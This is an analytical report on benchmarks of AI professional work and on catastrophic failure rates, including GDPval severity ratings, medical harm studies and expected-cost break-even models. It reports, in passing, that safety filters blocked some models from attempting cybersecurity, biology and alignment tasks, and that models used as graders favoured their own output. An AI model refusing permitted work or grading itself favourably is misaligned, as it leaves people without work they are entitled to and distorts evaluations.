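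### AI work that falls short of a fixed standard

Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers judged the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. In October, the two leading models averaged 65% on the rubric (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

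The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models met the contractor standard on the data centre analysis, so whether their work passed depended on which standard Epoch applied.

Every AI deliverable fell short of the employee standard. That failure rate can't be used directly as a, because some of the shortfalls may not be decisive, and an employee's draft on a busy day may fall short as well. It doesn't give u_A either, because the graders knew the work well and marked it by hand, so the score reflects the faults they noticed. We don't know how many of these a visiting expert would have caught in an hour or two. Using models as graders would introduce a different problem, since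 Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, is a much larger test. The group collected projects that professionals had already completed, many over days or weeks, and turned them into 1,490 task instances across 55 fields. They evaluated AI agents on 152 public tasks. Scripts score most of the work by comparing it with the expert's own output, within set tolerances. A minority of tasks, such as those involving video clips, need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

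The best system, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, earned full credit on 24.0% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code, managed 22.0%. Partial credit was much higher, as the results for Codex show:

| Difficulty tier | Tasks | Average score | Tasks with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 67 | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Broad sample of all fields | 55 | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Hardest | 38 | 11.2% | 0.0% |

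Many tasks award no points unless the work meets a certain condition. If an agent writes the cutting path for a machine tool and the tool would collide with the workpiece, the score is zero, however accurate the rest of the path is. A person reading the file might not notice the collision, but a script that simulates the cut will detect it. This kind of marking detects nearly all of the faults it covers.

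By this test, at least 76% of the AI work on these tasks had some fault. If graders had judged the same work by eye, u_A could have been anywhere from zero to that figure. The types of failure suggest that many of the faults would have been hard to see. Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught errors of interpretation least often.

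SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, launched its benchmark GDPx in November. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and that nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Some of the failures would never fool a grader, because safety filters blocked some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A blocked task counts as a failure, so it raises *a* but adds nothing to *u_A*.

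GDPx was also meant to be hard. Its makers wanted tasks that current models solve less than a fifth of the time, and wrote 206 of them with 14 specialist partners. That choice partly explains the 12% score at launch. The zeros in finance and law also partly reflect the scoring, since those tasks give no partial credit by default. Kan and colleagues consider GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models. They are right that it predates most current AI agents, though they are promoting a competitor to it.

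### Why these scores don't contradict high win rates

GPT-5.5 took part in three of these tests, so its results show how much the test matters:

| Test | What counts as a success | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Graders rate the work as good as or better than a professional's | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | The work earns full credit against an expert's output | 24.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators judge the work as good as or better than a paid professional's | 6.3% |

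The lowest figure, 6.3%, comes from comparing AI work with human work, not from a fixed pass mark. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports it, along with 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest rate at the time. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both make this kind of comparison, yet GPT-5.5's results on them differ by nearly 79 points. The index covers freelance projects such as architecture, 3D modelling, animation and audio, where models are weak and a client can often see or hear that something is wrong. Its evaluators also judge as a paying client would. Differences in the tasks, and perhaps in the instructions to evaluators, can therefore produce a gap this large even if evaluators miss no errors.

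AI success rates depend on the pass mark, even on the same tasks. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. As of late 2025, models reached 7, meaning usable without edits, on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", was at most 50% at any task length. In the Berkeley test, GPT-5.5's average score on the easiest tier was 26.6 points higher than its rate of full credit. Work that meets two thirds of the criteria can deservedly beat work that meets half, even though both would fail a strict test.

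Most of these tests don't score people. *Agents' Last Exam* uses the professional's output as the answer key, so the professional gets full marks by definition. Experts reviewed those outputs, but any mistake they missed would count against an agent that got the answer right. Epoch's standard is what it expects of its staff, who may not always meet it. SemiAnalysis compares the models only with one another.

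An AI's low pass rate is little help in predicting who would win a comparison unless humans are scored too. Suppose 24% of an AI's deliverables pass a strict test, a failure is decisive whenever the rival's work passes, and s is 60%. The table gives the AI's win rate at three possible human pass rates, both when graders notice every failure and when they notice half of each side's failures.

| Human pass rate | Full-detection win rate | Win rate if graders notice half | Effect of missed errors |
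|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.1% | 58.6% | 5.5 points too low |
| 50% | 42.0% | 49.1% | 7.1 points too high |
| 90% | 19.9% | 39.6% | 19.7 points too high |

Without a score for the professionals, it is unclear whether an AI that fails three quarters of the time should win most comparisons or only a fifth of them. Whether overlooked errors raise or lower the AI's win rate also depends on that score. They probably lower it on work like Mercor's, where the professionals rarely get everything right. If the professionals on the Berkeley tasks could reproduce their results nine times in ten, overlooked errors would greatly inflate the AI's win rate.

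### Judging the same deliverables both ways

To separate these explanations, a study has to have one group of graders compare AI and human deliverables blind, and another group, who don't know the verdicts, mark each one for correctness. The peer review study by Kim and colleagues came close, but the same scientists did both and marked for correctness first, so we can't tell from their preferences which errors they would have overlooked without that check.

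Mercor already has scored tables from accountants and AI models. To measure d_H and d_A, it could ask experienced accountants to compare these tables in unlabelled pairs without the answer key. Pairing the accountants' tables with Claude Opus 5's perfect ones would measure d_H but not d_A, because there would be no AI errors to miss. To measure d_A, Mercor could use tables from GPT-5, which made many errors on the same tasks.

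The Stanford researchers already know which answers the professors preferred. They could have lawyers mark the answers to the 24 clear-answer questions for correctness, with time to look things up. The answers are short, so this would be cheap. The marking would show how often a professor chose a wrong AI answer over a colleague's right one, and how often the reverse happened.

Such data would look different under each of the three explanations. If the choice of tasks explains the gap, the AI's win rate will also be low on the tasks where its pass rate is low. If strict marking explains it, the AI will keep winning after graders have seen the marks, because the human work failed too or the AI's failure was minor. If graders are missing errors, they will often choose AI work that failed over human work that passed, then change their minds when someone shows them the error.

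Doing this for the Berkeley tasks would take far more work. The original professional's output is what the AI's is compared against, so it can't also serve as the answer key. A second professional would have to redo each project from scratch, and many of them took days or weeks the first time.

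## How often AI work fails catastrophically, and what the reported shares leave out

A report in the wrong file format and a care plan that would injure a patient can both fail a strict test, and a pass rate counts them the same. Few studies grade failures by how much harm they would do. For professional work in general, the best-known figure comes from GDPval, where experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losses to be catastrophic. That figure covers only GPT-5's losses, not the rest of its work or any of the professionals' work.

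### How experts rated GPT-5's losses

Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks where GPT-5's work had lost to the professional's and asked other experts in the occupation to sort the losses into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was stronger | About 47% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not offensive or dangerous | About 27% |
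| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if used in real life | 2.7% |
| Model better | The new rater disagreed with the original grader | About 23% |

Nearly half of the ratings were for work a client could have used, so work can lose a comparison and still be usable.

The study's four examples of catastrophic work are insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud, and suggesting actions that will cause physical harm. Each failure counts once, although a shop can apologise for an insult and a wrong diagnosis may kill someone. The count therefore measures how often such failures happen, but not how much harm they do or how that harm should affect a decision to use AI.

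Severity ratings, like win rates, depend on the rater noticing the error. The examples of bad work are rambling nonsense, irrelevant answers and incoherent ones, which a rater can recognise at a glance. The store budget that leaves out December reads coherently, so a rater who doesn't add up the column will probably call it acceptable, even though it is unfit for use, and perhaps worse if the owner signs a lease based on it.

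The categories refer to "the model completion" and "the human completion", so the second group of experts apparently knew which was which. They also seem to have known that the first grader had preferred the human's work, since one option was to disagree with that grader. This could have made them look harder for faults in the AI's work, or made them less willing to overrule a colleague. They could not rate the two deliverables as equal. Raters who chose "model better" gave no severity rating, though the better deliverable can still be dangerous. Among the ratings that did grade severity, about 3.5% were catastrophic (2.7 ÷ 77).

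### From losses to all comparisons

The 2.7% is a share of losses. GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, so the share of all comparisons is

0.612 × 2.7% ≈ 1.65%

or about one in 60. Outside commentators have made the same calculation, and some of them took the result as GPT-5's overall rate of catastrophic failure. It would be that rate only if none of the work that won or tied was dangerous, and nobody rated that work for severity. If a share k of the wins and ties hides a catastrophic error, the total becomes

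1.65% + 0.39k

where 0.39 is GPT-5's win-or-tie rate of 38.8%, rounded. With k at 1% the total is about 2.0%, and with k at 5% it is about 3.6%.

k is hard to estimate. A grader who notices a dangerous error will normally reject the work, so wins and ties should contain such errors less often than losses do. That suggests a k below 2.7%, provided the severity raters identified all the dangerous work among the losses, but they may have missed some. If they identified only half of it, the true share among losses is 5.4%, the first term of the formula doubles to 3.3%, and a k of several per cent becomes more plausible. A grader comparing two files would also miss errors that escape an expert looking for faults. Dangerous work could even win more often than average if graders prefer confident wrong answers to cautious correct ones.

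So 1.65% is best treated as a rough lower bound, since raters can also call harmless work catastrophic. OpenAI could learn a little about k from data it already has. Three graders judged each deliverable, so some deliverables marked catastrophic after one grader rejected them may have won or tied with another. Those would be dangerous deliverables that a grader accepted. Finding dangerous deliverables that all three graders accepted would require auditing the wins.

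Rating only the losses also becomes less informative as models improve. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, so repeating the study with GPT-5.5 would leave most of the model's work unrated. For illustration, the last column below assumes that 2.7% of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic too.

| Share of wins and ties hiding a catastrophic error (k) | GPT-5, total | GPT-5.5, total if 2.7% of losses were catastrophic |
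|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.65% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 4.7% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom roughly doubles the total for GPT-5 and multiplies it by more than ten for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 total therefore depends almost entirely on the part that such a study would not examine.

A share of losses can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a newer model produces catastrophic work exactly as often as GPT-5, in 1.65% of comparisons, all of them losses, but loses only 29.1% of the time, as GPT-5.2 Thinking did. Catastrophic work would then make up 5.7% of its losses. A reporter could write that the share had doubled, even though the model was no more dangerous than GPT-5 and simply had fewer harmless losses.

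### How uncertain the 2.7% is

Patwardhan and colleagues don't state how many losses the experts re-rated or give a margin of error in their discussion of severity. If the experts rated every loss once, there were about 1,212 ratings, 33 of them catastrophic. If they rated only a sample, the number of catastrophic ratings could have been tiny. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at each count.

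| Losses rated | Catastrophic ratings | Range as a share of losses | Range as a share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 0.3% to 9.3% | 0.2% to 5.7% |
| 300 | 8 | 1.2% to 5.2% | 0.7% to 3.2% |
| 1,212 | 33 | 1.9% to 3.8% | 1.2% to 2.3% |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the ratings as independent. GPT-5 had nine comparisons on each task, so one misleading reference file could produce up to nine losses of the same kind. The paper also describes the catastrophic share sometimes as a share of ratings and sometimes as a share of failures. If several experts rated each loss, eight catastrophic ratings might mean eight losses that only one expert rated catastrophic, or three that nearly every expert did.

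An average over 44 occupations can hide a high rate of catastrophic failures in a few of them. Patwardhan and colleagues include registered nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists, with five public tasks each, or 15 of the 220 tasks. If all the catastrophic ratings came from these three occupations, about 24% of their comparisons would involve work rated catastrophic. The true distribution is surely less extreme, but a hospital and a property agency should not both plan around the 1.65% average.

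### Second opinions on losses only

The second group of experts preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. Counting those losses as wins would add 14.1 points (23% of 61.2%) to GPT-5's score, raising it from 38.8% to 52.9% and putting it ahead of the professionals.

That would be a mistake, because only the AI's losses were re-rated, which could raise its score but never lower it. If the two groups of experts judge in the same way, the first grader should prefer the human and the second the AI about as often as the reverse. Re-rating the wins and ties would then have overturned roughly 36% of them, lowering the score by about 14 points to where it started.

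GDPval's agreement figure provides a rough check on this. Fourteen points of disagreement in each direction makes 28%, which leaves 72% agreement, close to the 71% the benchmark reports. The match is only approximate, since the second raters probably weren't blind and couldn't declare ties. Still, it supports the authors' reading of the 23% as ordinary disagreement between experts.

### No rate for the professionals

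GDPval can't show how the 1.65% compares with the rate of catastrophic failure among its own professionals. A common reaction to the figure is that no profession would keep someone who failed catastrophically on one assignment in 60, and that may be true of surgeons. Graders clearly preferred GPT-5's work in 35.5% of comparisons, so the human deliverable lost about 700 times, but no one sorted those deliverables into acceptable, bad and catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their estimates of cost savings ignore the possibility that the human work was also undesirable.

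The AI's rate of catastrophic failure could look very different beside a human rate. In the contract law study, judges flagged the professors' answers as potentially harmful more than three times as often as the AI's. Those were quick answers, and harm to a student's learning is mild, so the ratio doesn't apply to catastrophic failures. But it isn't safe to assume the missing human rate is zero, particularly for insults and careless advice.

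The professionals in GDPval had an advantage here, too, because each completed a task they had written themselves. They would likely have fewer catastrophic failures than an ordinary, busy employee. Rating their deliverables for severity would therefore set a demanding standard for the AI, and would probably show a lower rate of catastrophic failure than in the profession as a whole.

### Severe harm in medical advice

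Medicine has the most careful severity ratings. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested models on 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The researchers listed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale covering both whether the patient should have it and how much harm would follow from getting it wrong. An automated grader then matched each model's advice to the listed actions.

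In the 2026 version of the study, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. These figures aren't directly comparable with GDPval's 1.65%, because Wu and colleagues count a case if the advice contains at least one severe error, and a typical case has about 42 actions on its list. They also count omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors. All four of GDPval's examples of catastrophe are things a model does, so a rater working from them could easily pass a plan that fails to order a critical test.

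The two definitions also treat inaction differently. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser that never recommends any action, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any real system. In GDPval, an AI that handed in an empty file would usually get a "bad" rating, since an empty file is useless but not offensive or dangerous. Because some action was critical in more than a third of Wu and colleagues' cases, the systems they tested had many chances to do severe harm.

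In one published example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was two weeks away and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with drugs beforehand to dampen a reaction, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but a grader without specialist knowledge might well prefer it because it looks careful and respects the patient's wishes.

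The rates depend heavily on how many physicians must agree. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise drops to a lower tier. If each physician independently recognised a truly severe error 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time, while at least two would do so 90% of the time. The unanimity rule therefore lowers the rates. The automated grader raises them, because it often scored an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues measured the potential for harm if a doctor followed the advice as it stood, and they warn against reading the results as rates of real injury.

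The researchers also tested doctors, but the results don't give a rate of severe harm to compare with the models' rate. In the first version of the study, ten internists worked through 30 of the cases without AI. On a safety score that combines mild, moderate and severe harm, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The later version compares 101 physicians with the models on another combined score, in which one severe error counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Neither score shows how often the doctors' plans were severely harmful, because a plan with one dangerous gap can score the same as a plan with several smaller ones.

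The two versions suggest that the best systems have become safer. The best model in the first version risked severe harm in about 8.7% of cases, while the lowest rate in the second was 2.9%. The scoring changed between versions, but probably didn't favor the newer systems, since the rate for doing nothing rose from about 29% to 37%. The highest rate changed little, from 22.2% to 24.6%. A hospital's risk therefore depends heavily on which system it buys, and a general rate for "AI" would be of little use to it.

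### What other tests count

Two other medical results fall between these extremes. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues found unsafe responses to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions, depending on the model. Mass General Brigham found that 7% of GPT-4's draft replies were unsafe if left unedited.

| Study | What counts as a severe failure | Share of what | AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
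| Patwardhan and colleagues | Harmful or dangerously wrong, in one expert's rating | Ratings of GPT-5's losses | 2.7% |
| The same, recalculated | The same | All of GPT-5's comparisons, with wins and ties assumed safe | 1.65% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 version | At least one error or omission that three physicians all rated severe | Specialist consultation cases | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Draelos and colleagues | Unsafe response | Patient questions | 5% to 13% |
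| Mass General Brigham | Unsafe if sent unedited | Draft replies to patients | 7% |

The last two studies used models at least as old as GPT-4o, so they are poor guides to current systems. But their researchers checked all the responses for unsafe answers, including those a reader would have been happy with, whereas GDPval's study left its wins and ties unexamined.

Averages over single attempts don't show how often a repeated task eventually goes wrong. OpenAI's HealthBench, which scores answers in health conversations against criteria written by doctors, also reports the worst score among several attempts at the same conversation. If each attempt has a 2% chance of a severe failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in 16 attempts is 28%. If the model instead fails every time on the same 2% of questions, the chance stays at 2%. The worst score doesn't measure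 how often severe harm occurs, because an answer can score badly for leaving out something useful, and even the worst of 16 answers may be harmless. GDPval has three attempts per task, so it could report how many tasks produced a catastrophic deliverable at least once, but the published shares don't show whether the failures came from one task or several.

Some harm never appears in the deliverable. An agent could post a customer's details on a public site while gathering data, then hand in a flawless report, and GDPval's graders would see only the report. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has an AI judge read the record of everything an agent did during a task and score each error, including exposing someone's personal information, from 0 to 10. The scale would be misleading as a count of catastrophes, because its middle band, from 3.5 to 5.5, includes errors that may not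 harm the client, such as repeated failures and running into limits on how often the agent may use a service.

Accuracy scores don't measure how severe errors are. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, the best agent got 59% of the harder tasks right. The failures included using simple interest when the client had asked for a Canadian method of compounding, and doubling the payroll by paying staff a full month's salary twice a month. A rater looking at the spreadsheet can't know whether the payroll mistake is "bad" or "catastrophic" in GDPval's terms, because that depends on whether anyone notices before the money goes out.

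The same study suggests which errors remain as agents improve. Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the erroneous attempts came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgment, and 13% from faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the eight weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. A spreadsheet that won't open can't do much damage because nobody can use it, but an error in one that looks finished could lead to everyone being paid twice. Severe failures may therefore not fall as much as failures overall.

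The same caution applies to the error figures that developers publish with new models. OpenAI reported that responses containing errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, on a set of real ChatGPT queries with identifying details removed. This figure doesn't show whether severe errors became less common, because a response with a wrong date counts the same as one with a wrong dose. If 100 of the older model's responses had contained errors, five of them severe, a 30% reduction would leave 70, which could include five severe ones or none.

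### Whether a newer figure exists

The 2.7% reported for GPT-5, which is now several generations old, seems to be the only catastrophic share anyone has published for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues repeated the same severity passage in the 2026 conference version of their paper. Their conference poster updated the win-or-tie rates but gave no new severity figure.

Current models probably produce dangerous work less often than GPT-5 did, judging by the fall in the lowest rates in the medical study. But applying GPT-5's 2.7% to a newer model's losses would be guesswork. The newer model would have far fewer losses, and the share of its losses that are catastrophic could be higher or lower than GPT-5's. Most of its work would be wins and ties, which the original study never rated.

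## Why rare severe errors can outweigh average preference in deployment decisions

Firms have to decide whether to use current AI systems without knowing how often those systems fail catastrophically. A win rate is a poor basis for that decision when some errors do far more harm than others, because it gives every comparison equal weight. An AI care plan that would have injured the patient counts as one loss, the same as AI slides that a grader liked slightly less than the person's.

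Harm is much less evenly spread, as the severity ratings of GPT-5's losses showed. The tasks also differ in size. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each public GDPval task at the wages needed to complete it, and got a median of $175, a mean of $398 and a maximum of $4,114. Wages probably understate how much the potential harm varies between tasks, since an hour's work on a lease can commit a shop to ten years of rent.

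A firm has to consider both how often each kind of failure happens and how much it costs. An AI that clients usually prefer can still be a bad choice if its rare failures cost more than the firm saves on all the other tasks.

### Expected cost per task

The expected net value of using AI for a task, compared with having a person do it, is

S − (r_A − r_H) × C

Using AI instead of people leaves a firm and its clients worse off overall if the additional severe failures that reach clients cost more than the firm saves. Suppose a firm saves $100 per task by using AI, but the share of tasks with such a failure rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If each failure costs the firm and its clients an average of $30,000, the additional failures cost $150 per task. The firm and its clients are then $50 worse off per task, even though 994 of every 1,000 tasks have no severe failure.

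People fail too, which is why the formula subtracts r_H. If their rate of severe failure equals the AI's, the second term disappears, and if it is higher, the term counts in the AI's favour. It can be hard to tell whether a person or an AI caused an error, as in a staffing report for Wellington's city council. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), the consultancy Deloitte mixed up current employees with vacant roles, so it counted them twice and overstated staffing costs by NZ$21.5 million. The NZ$435,000 report found 330 excess staff, while council papers put a more accurate number at 284, before allowing for other possible mistakes. Deloitte stands by its conclusions. The mayor said AI wrote much of the report, but nobody has shown that AI caused these errors, and an analyst could easily have made them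 without it.

The expected-loss formula counts a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000. A small practice that couldn't survive losing $1 million should give severe failures more weight than the formula does.

### What GDPval's cost model includes

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving, S, for a simple way of working. A professional runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The average cost per task is

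M + R + (1 − W) × H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, W the share of AI work the professional accepts, and H the cost of doing the task by hand. The authors put H at $361 and R at $86, and used GPT-5's 39.0% win-or-tie rate for W. They found the model 474 times cheaper than the professional, which makes M about 76 cents. The total is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

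so the firm saves about $54 per task, or 15%. The review takes up most of the possible gain. With these costs, a professional has to accept at least 24% of the model's work before trying it saves any money. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would raise the average cost to about $402.

The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out catastrophic mistakes, "which can be disproportionately expensive in some domains". The model also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing the human work. The paper says its results aren't meant to justify hiring or firing decisions.

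GPT-5's known catastrophic failures, about 1.65% of all comparisons, would do little harm in this workflow because they all come from work that graders rejected, which the professional redoes. The harm comes from severe errors in the 39% of work that the professional accepts and passes on, and GDPval did not measure how common those errors are.

A reviewer in an office also has a harder job than GDPval's graders did, because the reviewer has no professional's version to compare with the AI's. An omission like the missing deadline in Anna's tax case would be harder to notice, so some of the dangerous work that GDPval's graders rejected could get past a reviewer.

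### How costly a failure has to be

Let k again be the share of accepted AI work that hides a severe error. If k is 1%, a severe failure reaches the client on 0.39% of tasks, because the professional accepts only 39% of the AI's work. The saving is gone once the average failure costs

$54 ÷ 0.0039 ≈ $13,800

If k is 5%, the break-even cost is about $2,800. Both figures are thresholds, not estimates of what GPT-5's failures cost, and neither accounts for severe errors by the professionals. With k at 1%, the break-even cost would double to about $27,700 if 0.5% of the professionals' work contained a severe error. If their rate were 1% or more, there would be no break-even cost, because the AI workflow would be cheaper and at least as safe.

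Two other changes to the cost model would also favour the AI. If a supervisor also spent $86 reviewing the human's work, the saving per task would rise to $88, and the break-even cost at a k of 1% would rise to about $22,500. In the model, the professional redoes all the AI work that lost to the human version, although much of it was usable. If the professional redid only the work that GDPval's experts rated bad or catastrophic, about 18% of the total, the saving would be about $209 and the break-even cost about $25,500.

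A higher win rate helps less than one might expect. The table assumes that newer models cost the same as GPT-5 to run and to review:

| Share of AI work accepted | Saving per task | Break-even cost if k is 0.1% | If k is 1% | If k is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | $54 | $138,000 | $13,800 | $2,800 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | $220 | $259,000 | $25,900 | $5,200 |
| 100% | $274 | $274,000 | $27,400 | $5,500 |

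Going from GPT-5's win-or-tie rate to GPT-5.5's quadruples the saving but less than doubles the break-even cost of a failure, because the client relies on AI work more than twice as often. Even if professionals accepted everything the AI produced, a failure rate k of 1% would wipe out the saving once a failure cost $27,400. Cutting k from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the break-even cost by ten. A firm whose failures are expensive therefore has more to gain from measuring k than from a few extra points of win rate.

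Trying the model repeatedly has the same limitation. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a professional who keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is acceptable. This makes the work 1.63 times cheaper than doing it by hand, a saving of about $139 per task. But the client then relies on AI work for every task instead of 39% of them. The saving and the number of hidden errors rise in the same proportion, so the break-even cost stays at about $13,800 for a k of 1%. (The authors think this calculation is hard on the model, since a professional would improve the instructions after each failed attempt and get faster at reviewing.)

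The calculation already includes one review, and k covers the errors that review misses. A second reviewer could check the accepted work for another $86, but this would raise the break-even cost for GPT-5 only if they caught more than 62% of the remaining severe errors. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate leaves more money for checking, so catching 33% would be enough. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30% of planted major errors, and the errors left after a first review are likely to be harder to find. Paying a second reviewer to reread the work may therefore not be worthwhile, but paying one to recalculate the totals might be.

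Errors do get past reviewers in practice, but nobody has a good measure of how often. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) covers a survey in which more than six in ten financial services professionals believed that an AI-generated error had made it into work for clients. The headline overstates this finding, because respondents reported only what they believed and the survey didn't include an audit of any firm's work. Even if they were all right, each could have answered "yes" because of a single error among thousands of documents.

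### What two published failures cost

In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report* says that DEWR published the report on 4 July 2025, and that in August it emerged that some of its references didn't exist. A welfare academic noticed the problem, not a reviewer at Deloitte or an official. DEWR emailed the firm a media enquiry which said the academic had found "a significant number of errors".

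Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 (about US$63,000) of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives. Deloitte (2025) also sent the department a letter of apology in October. One such refund would cancel the $54 saved on each of nearly 1,170 GDPval tasks. The comparison is rough because a months-long review is a far bigger job than a GDPval task, and AI could save far more on it. The refund also excludes other losses from the errors, such as the time officials and Deloitte's staff spent on the corrections.

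This error was largely reversible, and reversibility is another common reason given for not worrying about rare failures. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes a department spokesman saying that the substance of the review was retained and its recommendations hadn't changed. A critic quoted in the same article replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed method. The department replaced the report with a corrected version in October, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections on 3 February 2026. Fixing the errors took months, and the client had already published them.

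Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that Steven Feldman, a lawyer in a New York trademark lawsuit, filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotes three times. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment against his client, Affable Avenue, which means the company lost without a decision on the merits. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that the client's remaining remedy is probably to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

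Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge, in what appears to be the same case, ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. This is the only published dollar figure, and it doesn't include whatever the client lost with the lawsuit. The case is a poor example of bad luck with a rare error, since the lawyer kept filing unchecked citations after court orders and the threat of sanctions. Checking each citation carefully once would probably have prevented all of the damage.

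Clients bear many of the costs of severe errors, so a firm that counts only its own savings will overuse AI. Liability can partly correct this. Webber and Newkirk (2026), in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers*, warn that firms may have to pay for such harm and that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification.

Reversible errors lower C, the average cost of a failure, but a few irreversible ones can keep it high. Suppose a firm catches 90% of the severe errors in its accepted AI work before they do any damage and spends $400 correcting each one, while the other 10% cost $50,000 each. The average is then

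0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,360

For GPT-5, that is well below the break-even cost of $13,800 if k is 1%, but nearly twice the break-even cost of $2,800 if k is 5%. Without a rough estimate of k, the firm can't tell whether it is above or below break-even. The Australian and New York cases don't help estimate k, because they became public only after someone found the errors, and there is no count of similar documents that had no errors or whose errors nobody found.

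### What happens over many tasks

A small risk on each task adds up over a year's work. Suppose a firm uses GPT-5's work without any review and catastrophic failures occur independently on 1.65% of tasks. The chance of at least one in 100 tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.0165)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81%

The 1.65% is a rough lower bound for one older model, so the 81% isn't a forecast for current systems. Review lowers the risk, but how much again depends on k. If the professional accepts 39% of GPT-5's work and redoes the rest without severe errors, the chance of at least one severe error in 100 tasks is about 32% if k is 1% and 86% if k is 5%. The risk also accumulates for people working alone, and a professional who fails severely on 0.5% of tasks has about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 100.

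Short trials are a poor way to learn about severe failures, which could do the most damage. At a severe failure rate of 1.65% per task, a firm that tries the AI on 20 tasks has a 72% chance of seeing none. The trial would still give the firm a fair idea of the AI's average quality and whether staff like its work, since every task provides evidence about both.

AI models can answer easy questions correctly most of the time and still fail to do so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if the model was right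 consistently, across repeated tries and all four variants, so they made at least one error in about one group in seven.

The top five models could solve every group when the researchers gave them several tries and counted the best, so they had the ability to answer but sometimes failed to use it. The gap between a model's best performance and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

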